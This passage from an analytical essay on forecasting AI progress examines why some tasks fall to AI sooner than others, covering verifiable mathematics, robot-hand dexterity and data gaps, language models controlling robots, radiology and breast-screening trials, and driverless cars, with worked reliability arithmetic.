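AI was well ahead of the forecasts in mathematics but not in organising events, as Jason Wei's rule would predict. The author warns that milestones chosen because they are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI, so the list probably makes AI look more capable overall than it is.

The card game Slay the Spire fits the rule poorly. It has exact rules and a clear result, yet one project's agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. A verifier helps when developers train a model against it, but the forecast ruled out special training on the game, and these agents had none. That probably explains much of the difference from Go.

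The ambiguous result in mathematics is more informative because it separates proving a theorem, which Lean can check, from explaining the proof, which no program can check in the same way. By August, AI agents had found formally verified answers to more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper. The same gap appeared with the Riemann hypothesis. Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted his code was full of junk but pointed out that it compiled. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

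There is evidence that the line between checkable and open-ended work is blurred. The Olympiad proofs of 2025 were written in prose, which no program could check with certainty. Tasks that are easy to check also tend to be digital, well documented and easy to describe, so some of the apparent effect of checking may come from those features.

Forecasters differ on how far success in mathematics will carry over to other tasks. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Williams thinks the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, leaving models that can prove the hardest theorems but struggle to plan a wedding. These views are compatible for now, because there is no definite test of whether a wedding plan is good.

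Ease of checking is much less useful for predicting dates. Lean could have checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis years before anyone had one, and it checks proofs of Olympiad problems and Millennium problems in the same way. Within a week of Alpöge's announcement, traders in a real-money market raised the probability that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low.

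## Physical action: games and robotics

Researchers can describe a robot and a game-playing program with the same mathematics. At each step, the system observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward. Training adjusts the system to maximize its average total reward. A game-playing program might move a character and be rewarded for winning, while a robot might bend a finger and be rewarded for turning an object the right way round. Because the same algorithm can train both, a forecaster might expect success in games to carry over to robots.

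OpenAI used the same training system for a video game and a robot hand. Its program OpenAI Five learned the game Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight in real time, by playing against itself. It beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, after OpenAI had already used the system on the hand.

### Turning a block

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, placed a block on the palm of a humanoid hand with 24 joints. The hand had to turn the block to a random orientation, then to another, and so on until it dropped the block. If dₜ is the angle between the block and its target at step t, the reward was

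rₜ = dₜ − dₜ₊₁,

plus 5 for reaching the target and minus 20 for dropping the block. The learning software was the Dota 2 version, without any modifications.

All the training took place in a simulator, where 6,144 processor cores produced about two years of practice per hour. The simulator only roughly matched the real hand. For example, it treated objects in contact as perfectly rigid and turned the joints directly, whereas the real hand pulls them with tendons.

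A network trained in one simulator might come to depend on that simulator's errors, so the researchers used *domain randomisation*. They trained the network in many versions of the simulator, with friction between 70% and 130% of its usual value, masses between 50% and 150%, and varying delays, sensor noise and small random pushes. A network that copes with all of these has a better chance of coping with reality. The network also had a memory, which let it adapt to the version it was in. After it had handled a block for five seconds, the contents of its memory showed in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

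The table shows how many turns in a row the hand typically completed. Each trial stopped at 50.

| Where and how | Median successful turns |
|---|---|
| Simulator, full randomisation | 50 |
| Real hand, full randomisation | 13 |
| Real hand, full randomisation, network without memory | 3 |
| Real hand, no variation in physical properties | 2 |
| Real hand, no randomisation | 0 |

The game algorithm therefore transferred, but only after a great deal of work on the simulator that Dota 2 had not required. Randomisation also increased the simulated practice the network needed to learn the task, from about 3 years in a single simulator to about 100 years across all the randomised versions. The skill was also fairly specific. After extra training on an eight-sided prism, the real hand managed a median of 5 turns, and it never managed more than a few with a sphere.

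### Solving a Rubik's cube

A year later, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) automated the randomisation. Training began in a single simulated environment, and the software widened the range of conditions whenever the network performed well. The best network trained for several months.

An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, so the network only had to carry out the moves. Solving a thoroughly scrambled cube took 43 steps, with 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. In ten trials, the hand completed at least half of the steps six times and all of them twice. The cube in these trials had built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the hand got halfway twice and never finished. A network trained with the hand-picked ranges from 2018 never got halfway, even with the sensors.

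The hand was already good at individual steps. If each one succeeded independently with probability p, then

p⁴³ = 0.2, so p ≈ 0.963.

For the hand to solve the cube nine times in ten, its failure rate per step would have to fall from about 3.7% to about 0.25%, a fifteenfold improvement.

In this experiment, conventional software easily handled the part that people find puzzling, while the part that any child can do took months of training. The roboticist Hans Moravec had described this general pattern in 1988, observing that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained the pattern, now called *Moravec's paradox*, by arguing that evolution has refined our senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, so we do very difficult things without noticing the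 difficulty. Abstract reasoning, he argued, is recent, and we are probably not very good at it.

Like the Olympiad results, Moravec's paradox is a good reason not to rank tasks by how hard people find them. It is less useful for ranking physical skills or predicting when AI will master them. Recognising objects is also an ancient skill, yet computers improved at it rapidly once researchers had ImageNet.

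### What games offer that robots don't

A Dota 2 program practises in the same software it will compete in. A robot has to practise either in a simulator, which is fast but inaccurate, or in the real world, which is slow. In simulation, the block-turning network got its 100 years of practice in about 50 hours. A thousand real hands working day and night would have needed more than five weeks, with people standing by to pick up the blocks.

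In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), the roboticist Ken Goldberg explains why better simulators haven't removed this problem. He says that handling objects depends on tiny deformations, on edges and surfaces that come in and out of contact, and on friction that varies with microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips, where these details matter less.

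Later practice fits this distinction. Figure, a humanoid robot company, says in *Introducing Helix 02* that it trained its robot's balance and movement controller entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 randomised environments running in parallel. Researchers still use OpenAI's automatic randomisation for robot hands, as in *EigenDEXplore* (2026).

Hardware also breaks in the real world, which Andrychowicz and colleagues called one of the key challenges of their project. Repairs often changed the robot hand slightly, and even slight changes could greatly affect performance. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the 2018 network on their updated equipment, its median number of turns fell from 13 to 2.

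Success is also harder to measure in robotics than in games. Dota 2 software records who won, but OpenAI needed a cage of cameras to track its robot hand and, for its best Rubik's cube results, sensors inside the cube. No simple sensor can detect whether a robot has tidied a living room.

Finally, every copy of a game is the same, while robots differ in their joints, grippers and cameras. Physical Intelligence offers customers a general model, but they still upload their own data and fine-tune the model for their application (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Each new robot body may require less new data than before, though. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that one of the company's models folded clothes with two industrial arms after seeing folding demonstrations only on much smaller, hobby-grade arms.

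### Why OpenAI closed its robotics team

OpenAI closed the team in October 2020. OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba, who had worked on the hand, discussed the decision in the Gradient Dissent podcast episode *What could make AI conscious?* Oitzman (2021), in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*, quotes him as saying that the team had expected to go "very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning", which is the strongest form of the games analogy. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, he says that OpenAI could make gigantic progress wherever it had access to data, and that the lack of data had held robotics back.

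Zaremba also said he still believed quite strongly in the approach for robotics, though he doubted it was the best route to general intelligence. The closure is therefore good evidence that OpenAI had found better uses for its researchers, but only moderate evidence that the method had reached its limit.

### The robot data gap

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Training a robot in the same way requires video matched with the robot's motor commands, and in August 2025 he estimated that the largest such dataset contained about one year of data. At that rate, he wrote, collecting enough data for a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years.

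He meant this as a provocation, and the date depends almost entirely on a constant collection rate. If the amount collected each year doubled, starting from one year of data, the total after n years would be 2ⁿ − 1, which reaches 100,000 in about 17 years.

Data collection did speed up. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, lists a dataset of more than 270,000 hours from the company Generalist AI. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) used about 20,000 hours from nine kinds of robot. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used over 100,000 hours that people recorded with handheld grippers, without a robot. Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort packages commercially. The table converts all of these to years of continuous recording.

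| Data | Years |
|---|---|
| Text and images for a large vision-language model | 100,000 |
| All videos on YouTube | 35,000 |
| Generalist AI | 31 |
| Ambi Robotics | 22 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 11 |
| *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* | 2.3 |

Even the largest of these robot datasets is more than 3,000 times smaller than Goldberg's target. An hour of robot data may also be less useful than an hour of text. *Physical AI* points out that successive moments of a robot's movement are very similar, so much of a robot dataset behaves like repeated data. But nobody knows whether a robot needs as much data as a language model, particularly if it starts from a model that has already learned from text and images.

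Some companies hope to close the gap with recordings of people. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced plans to collect first-person video in homes, and reported that robots trained only on such video could find their way through cluttered rooms. Navigation involves much less contact than folding a towel, so this was an easier test than it may sound. By September 2026, Figure's dataset was growing by about 35 minutes every second, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家"考核家务"*, from the Chinese news outlet 腾讯科技. That is 2,100 years of recordings per year, enough to reach 100,000 years in about 48 years, or much sooner if the rate keeps rising.

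Goldberg doubts that video can replace robot data, because recovering precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images is an unsolved problem. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues found in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* that recordings of people helped only once a model had already trained on sufficiently varied robot data. The two kinds of data therefore seem to complement each other, so a forecaster shouldn't simply add together the hours of each.

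Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots as they work and use it to train them. General-purpose robots don't exist yet, so he suggests starting with robots that do narrow jobs, such as sorting packages. Conventional engineering can make these robots reliable enough to sell, and the data they collect can then help robots learn similar skills. He expects learning from data to produce general-purpose robots eventually.

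### Whether robots will follow language models

The argument about data is part of a newer analogy between robotics and language modeling. Language models improved steadily as companies trained larger networks on more text, so by this analogy robots should improve in the same way once there is enough robot data. A *robot foundation model* applies this approach by pretraining one large network on many tasks, and often on many robots. Most of these networks turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

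For language models, the prediction error L falls roughly as a *power law* in the amount of data D,

L = A·D⁻ᵇ,

so every doubling of the data multiplies the error by the same factor, 2⁻ᵇ. Generalist AI reported a power law for robot data too, and found that small models stopped improving. NVIDIA researchers found a slightly different pattern with recordings of people, in which every doubling subtracted the same amount from the error. Their line fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.9983), and robots also completed more of their tasks as the recordings increased. This trend cannot continue indefinitely, because the error would eventually drop below zero.

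These results are encouraging, but *RoboJEPA* (October 2026) still called scaling laws in robotics "largely an open question". Predicting movements accurately is also different from completing a task. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly scaled up variety, which helps robots cope with new objects and places but does little to make their movements more precise.

The clearest test of pretraining came in September 2026, when Figure had its robots tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed in 30 rented San Francisco Bay Area homes they had never entered. Robots running the Helix 2.5 model succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%) in a blind evaluation, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A model with the same design and training on the three chores, but no pretraining on human behaviour, succeeded only 9% of the time, so the pretraining must have caused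 the difference.

Figure scored the trials strictly. A robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, for example, and failed if a person had to step in for safety even once. Figure called the results "zero-shot", but only the homes and objects were new. The robots had practised all three chores elsewhere. Others in the industry said the model doesn't really generalise, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, saw a substantial gap between these demonstrations and dependable housework.

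How well a model performs in unfamiliar situations depends a lot on what is unfamiliar. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tested the model VLAct on multi-step tasks with objects it had not seen in training. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, on tasks that were themselves new.

| Model | What was new | Success rate | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
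| VLAct | Objects | 82.5%, with partial credit | 47.5% for a baseline model |
| Helix 2.5 | Homes and objects | 56% | 9% without pretraining |
| π0.5 | Tasks | 24% | 0% to 100% on familiar tasks |

The tests differ too much to compare the models, but they suggest that robot models are better at doing a familiar task with new things than at doing a new task. In this respect, robot models were still well behind language models.

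### Language models as robot controllers

In late 2026 the analogy began to hold, though in a way few of its supporters seem to have expected. General-purpose language models started to control robots themselves, often by writing code. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how a member of OpenAI's new robotics staff connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth attempt was remarkably good.

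*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with conventional control software on a two-armed robot. On the harder of two object-selection tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time and the conventional software 30%. Each attempt cost about $5, and the researchers had to adjust the setup because the model responded slowly.

The robotics company XDOF runs a test called Ember-0, in which a two-armed robot attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times and people label the mistakes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt. No earlier model had done either, and all 143 of their valid attempts at the T-shirt had failed.

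Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests into one index. In November 2026, language models ranked first and second, ahead of every model designed for robots. For two years, the odds that the leading system would outscore π0, the best system in October 2024, had doubled about every five months. From September 2026, they doubled about every five weeks.

Part of this looks like a genuine transfer from one task to another. Across 21 language models, those that were better at programming usually ranked higher at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra was 382 points above the level that its programming scores predicted. On this index, 400 points multiply the odds by 10, so 382 points multiply them by

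10^(382/400) ≈ 9.

Playground suspects that AI companies have begun training their models specifically for robots, although public results can't confirm this. If they have, a forecast based on programming alone would have missed a large part of the improvement.

These systems are still slow and expensive. On one benchmark with real robots, the best language model fully completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. Playground calculates that the best model would complete about nine in ten of these tasks within a year at the pace of progress since September, but only about a quarter at the pace of the previous two years. The faster trend is based on less than three months of results.

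Language models may also need less practice with each new body. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test with a simulated humanoid, each model gets only five practice runs per task and can keep just its own notes and code from them.

### Brooks's objection about touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks the comparison with language models leaves out the most important input. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he looks at three earlier successes of learning from large datasets: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In all three, he argues, engineers first put the raw signal into a form that suited the problem. For instance, speech recognisers usually cut the sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using techniques developed to keep speech intelligible over the telephone. People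 had spent decades or centuries learning to store and transmit sounds, pictures and text.

Nobody has a comparable technology for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. A video of a hand records none of what they sense. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

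In the terms of Bartha's test, Brooks claims that the successes in speech, vision and language depended on a feature that dexterity lacks. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoid robots to match human manual work within decades. He also expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away, so nobody can check that forecast until 2035.

Touch data is indeed missing, but it is less clear that every manual task needs it. The woman did light the match, although she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand. OpenAI's robot hand turned blocks without using its fingertip touch sensors, which the researchers ignored because the simulator could not reproduce their readings. For many tasks, touch may therefore affect speed and reliability more than whether the task can be done. Like other shared-difficulty arguments, Brooks's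 is also vulnerable to workarounds, such as cameras close to the fingers or many easy retries.

### Laundry and LEGO

Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on why robots learned to fold laundry before other manual work. Folding a towel requires only a simple pinching grip, little force and a precision of one to three centimetres, and the robot can see whether its grip is good. Building with LEGO, by contrast, requires the robot to line up the studs to within a fraction of a millimetre and then press hard enough to join the bricks without breaking what it has already built.

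In an earlier survey, run in 2016 by Katja Grace and others, AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do both tasks. The median estimate for folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee was 5.6 years, or around the start of 2022. The median for assembling any LEGO set from its instructions, without specialised robot hardware, was 8.4 years, or around the end of 2024.

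The laundry forecast was at least several years too early. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Physical Intelligence's models already fold laundry for the company's partners. One model in *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) folded a towel in all five trials under familiar conditions and in four of five under unfamiliar ones. But neither result shows that robots can match a shop employee's speed or skill with a pile of mixed clothes, and spreading out a T-shirt was still a first for Ember-0 in November 2026.

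The same respondents expected AI to beat the best players of the video game StarCraft II in 6 years, almost the same as their estimate for laundry. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players after about three years. That fell slightly short of the survey's standard, but AI clearly succeeded at the game years before it did at laundry. Respondents who thought of both tasks as sequences of actions would have had little reason to expect this, but asking where AI would get its practice would have suggested that the game would come first.

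Assembling LEGO appears further off than laundry, as the respondents expected. The closest evidence comes from tasks that require fitting one object into another. In *Embodied Interpretability*, π0.5 placed a wine bottle in a rack every time but never put an object onto a square peg or a shape into a shape sorter, even though it had trained on both tasks. A forecaster scoring *physical interaction* as a feature should therefore consider how precise the contact has to be, not only whether the task involves a robot.

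The precision a task requires has predicted the order in which AI masters these tasks better than it has predicted when. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026. Over the next three months, the leading system's odds of success on those tasks rose 21-fold.

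## Required reliability: image recognition, radiology and driving

The robot hand rarely failed at any given step of solving the Rubik's cube, yet it usually failed to finish. Many jobs have far more steps, or far more serious consequences for mistakes. A forecaster can therefore correctly infer from a good test score that AI has a skill, and still misjudge whether it can do the job.

### Small error rates in long tasks

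As with the cube, a job of n independent steps goes perfectly with probability pⁿ, where p is the chance of success at each step. For 1,000 steps,

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, while 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

An ordinary benchmark could hardly distinguish these two systems. On a test of 1,000 single steps, the worse one would get a perfect score more than a third of the time. When errors are rare, pⁿ is close to e^(−n(1−p)), where n(1 − p) is the expected number of errors in the job. A job ten times as long therefore requires a tenth of the error rate for the same chance of success.

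Real steps are rarely independent. A blurry scan or a snowstorm makes many steps hard at once, so errors cluster. If the average step succeeds 99.9% of the time, as many as 99.9% of jobs could go perfectly when all the failures fall in the same few jobs, but none will if every job contains exactly one failure. The formula is also too pessimistic when a system can recover from errors, as a driver does after drifting slightly out of lane.

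A backup is also less useful when it makes the same errors as the first reader. Two readers who each miss 20% of cancers would together miss only 4% if their misses were independent, but 20% if they missed the same ones. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists with AI support missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found only 16 that they had missed without it. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa describes a 2004 trial of much older software in which specialists using it found barely half of the cancers, while a group without it found 68%. Many of those using the software seemed to take the absence of a warning as a sign that the image showed no cancer.

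### Hinton's forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped build the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, made the best-known forecast about AI in medicine. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, he said that people "should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. He repeated both figures to Mukherjee (2017) in *AI versus MD*, an article in The New Yorker.

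The source task was image recognition. Donnelly (2017), in *Knowing how (automated medicine)*, quotes the general principle from the same article, that "any old classification problem where you have a lot of data" was going to be solved. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in Toronto, found the argument compelling at the time. Radiology had digital images, plenty of past diagnoses to learn from and fairly clear right answers. In 2017 the model CheXNet, trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists.

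Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from the advice to stop training radiologists, which also depends on their other work. Hinton later made a similar distinction. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

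### From test images to hospital scans

Five years was much too short a forecast even for image analysis alone. CheXNet's result covered one finding on one kind of image. Mousa says most radiology models look for a single finding, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's work. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans. Models are concentrated there partly because rarer scans provide too few labelled examples. The restriction to single findings may be easing. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, describes a product in development that would draft reports covering more than 100 findings.

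Accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a model processes images from another hospital, which may use different scanners or record data differently. Developers often leave blurry images and uncertain diagnoses out of their training data, so the models learn from the cases doctors find easiest. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

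Software can do well in trials and then fail in practice. US regulators approved computer-aided detection for mammograms (breast X-rays) in 1998 after promising trials, and by 2010 clinicians were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics that adopted it did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. The software was far cruder than a modern neural network, so its failure is weak evidence about today's systems, though stronger evidence that wide use doesn't prove a tool works.

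Human scores depend on the setting too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports on radiologists who reread mammograms from routine screening as part of a test in which half the women had cancer. In the test they found 81% of the cancers, up from 61% in the original screening, but cleared 67% of the healthy women, down from 98%. Radiologists evidently report cancer more often when they expect more of it. A claim that AI beats radiologists on a test may therefore rest on a human score that radiologists would not get at work.

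General-purpose models improved quickly in raw accuracy. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five of them on 50 difficult cases. Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model 30%. Two months later, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, a new Google model reached 51%.

The second version of the test, with 200 cases and a maximum score of 2,000, also measured whether models expressed uncertainty when they were likely to be wrong. A confident answer earned 10 points if correct and lost 10 if wrong, while "I don't know" scored zero. A model that confidently answered every case and got 120 right would score 400. One that confidently answered only 100 cases, got 90 right and answered "I don't know" to the rest would score 800, despite making fewer correct diagnoses.

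The best model was nearly as accurate as the radiologists. But when the score also included confidence, the radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. A forecaster who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of this gap, though it may already be smaller because Anthropic has since released stronger models.

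### A trial in ordinary screening

Breast screening provides the best evidence from real practice. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, which was screened without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

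| Result | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in detection was statistically significant, but the difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not. The figures in the table work out to about 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.0 without. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening; only slightly fewer turned up afterwards. Some of the additional cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening.

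The trial shows that radiologists with AI can do at least as well as two radiologists, with less reading. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial does not show how well AI does by itself. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared the software alone with the first human reader on about 116,000 cases from five screening services. The software found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the reader found 7.54. The software would also have called back 65 women per 1,000 for further tests, compared with 55 for the reader, which is between five and six extra callbacks for each extra cancer found.

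Hinton's forecast had come true for this one kind of image by his outer limit of ten years, but not for radiology as a whole. In a later talk, summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton said he had underestimated the time by about a factor of three, which would extend his original five-year forecast to about 2031.

### Reading scans and being a radiologist

Following Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have made a shortage worse. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, by Quiroz-Gutierrez, quotes an economist who says the number of radiologists working in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. There were 7,469 open job postings in May 2026, and average pay in 2025 was $571,000, up 9% in a year. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) also reports that the San Francisco Bay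 Area is short of about 600 radiologic technologists, but technologists take images and don't interpret them, so their shortage has little to do with Hinton's forecast.

These numbers are a poor test of whether AI can read scans. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. One of Mousa's readers objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images, so the share may be higher today.

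Suppose AI took over the whole 36% and everything else stayed the same. Hospitals could handle the same number of scans with 64% of the radiologists. But if scans became faster and cheaper and doctors ordered 56% more of them, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before, since 0.64 × 1.56 ≈ 1. The number of scans per insured patient did rise by 60% between 2000 and 2008, as American hospitals replaced film with digital images. Radiologists could therefore remain fully employed whether AI reads scans perfectly or badly.

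### From the freeway to every road

People made a similar leap when forecasting driverless cars. By 2016 Tesla's Autopilot could steer a car and keep its distance on a freeway while the driver supervised. That October Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York, a route that is nearly all freeway, without anyone touching the controls. Tesla did not make the trip in time. In April 2019 Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020, but Tesla had none on the road that year.

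Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, gives more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The article also reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Driverless service reached city streets before freeways, roughly the reverse of what one would expect from the freeway analogy. As of November 2026, Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Freeways have no pedestrians or crossings and are easier for most of every trip. But a car at freeway speed has less time to correct a mistake and cannot safely stop in its lane when its software fails to interpret the scene,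 so the same error does more harm.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* that one car had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

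Cars rarely meet a police officer deliberately holding back traffic, but there are many kinds of rare event. Imagine 10,000 kinds, each of which a car meets once in 100 million miles. Together they turn up once every 10,000 miles, or about once a year for an ordinary driver. A developer who has recorded 10 million miles would expect to have seen only about one in ten of them, because the chance of having met any particular kind is

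1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095.

The numbers are made up, but they show why early progress can mislead. Developers fix the most common problems first, so early fixes each remove many errors and later ones remove very few. This is hard to see in a perception benchmark because the score is an average across images, most of which are ordinary.

Because deaths are rare, it also takes a long time to prove that a car is safe. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is below one per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death, since e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. Even Waymo's 270 million miles would fall slightly short. Injury crashes are much more common, so the evidence on them is far stronger.

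### Capability, law and cost

Radiology and driving both face obstacles unrelated to AI's ability, and these don't count against a forecast about what AI can do. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace many radiologists, but AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes that.

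None of these rules prevents radiologists from using AI as an assistant, so their experience with it gives rough evidence of how much of the delay came from the software's limited ability rather than the rules. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all. In a 2025 survey of people who had started piloting or deploying it, only 19% reported a high degree of success. If the software had been clearly better than radiologists and only the law had kept it from working alone, more radiologists would probably have relied on it. Limited ability therefore seems to explain much of the delay until about 2025.

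Law and liability have since become relatively larger obstacles to automating mammogram reading. In September 2026 the German company Vara announced the first European certification for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal with no radiologist reading it. Vara says the obstacles were that accuracy can change when a system is used with new equipment or patients, and that European law requires human oversight. It says the algorithms' performance had little to do with it, though Vara sells the product and has a reason to speak well of them. The first obstacle is also a problem of ability, since a system that becomes less accurate on a new scanner is not yet reliable.

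A legal requirement can itself be a test of ability. To win US approval for software that reads scans without a physician, a developer has to show that the software will refuse scans it cannot read properly. Regulators have approved IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It accepts only adults who have not already been diagnosed with such damage, and it stops if a photograph is poor. Its maker covers the clinic's liability if the software is wrong.

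In driving, law explains even less of the early delay. Musk's 2017 trip could have gone ahead with someone behind the wheel, ready to take over, so Tesla did not need permission to run a driverless car. The cars' own mistakes prompted the legal order of November 2026, and Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. Cost may be a bigger reason that Waymo serves only 13 areas, but its safety figures can't show whether it is.

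### Tolerance of error as a feature

Some uses of image recognition spread much faster. Mousa notes that software makes 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. Moderation also involves sorting huge numbers of items into categories, but a platform can restore a post that it removed by mistake. Moderation resembles image recognition about as closely as radiology does, so the difference in how harmful mistakes are probably explains much of the difference in adoption.

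A forecaster scoring *tolerance of error* as a feature should therefore compare the error rate the target task can tolerate with the rate the system now achieves under the conditions of the job. If the tolerable rate is a hundred times lower, a high benchmark score is little reason to expect the capability soon. It also matters whether somebody will catch a mistake in time, and whether the system can recognise a hard case and hand it over.

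Where errors have serious consequences, developers tend to begin with the part of the task the system does most reliably. IDx-DR accepts only good photographs, and Waymo drives only in chosen areas. Vara's software is allowed to report only the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal. At least one radiologist still reads all the others, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. A forecast that AI will "read mammograms" without a radiologist has come true for the clearly normal ones, and whoever judges the forecast will have to decide whether that is enough to count it as correct.

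## Models that predict AI performance from the features of tasks

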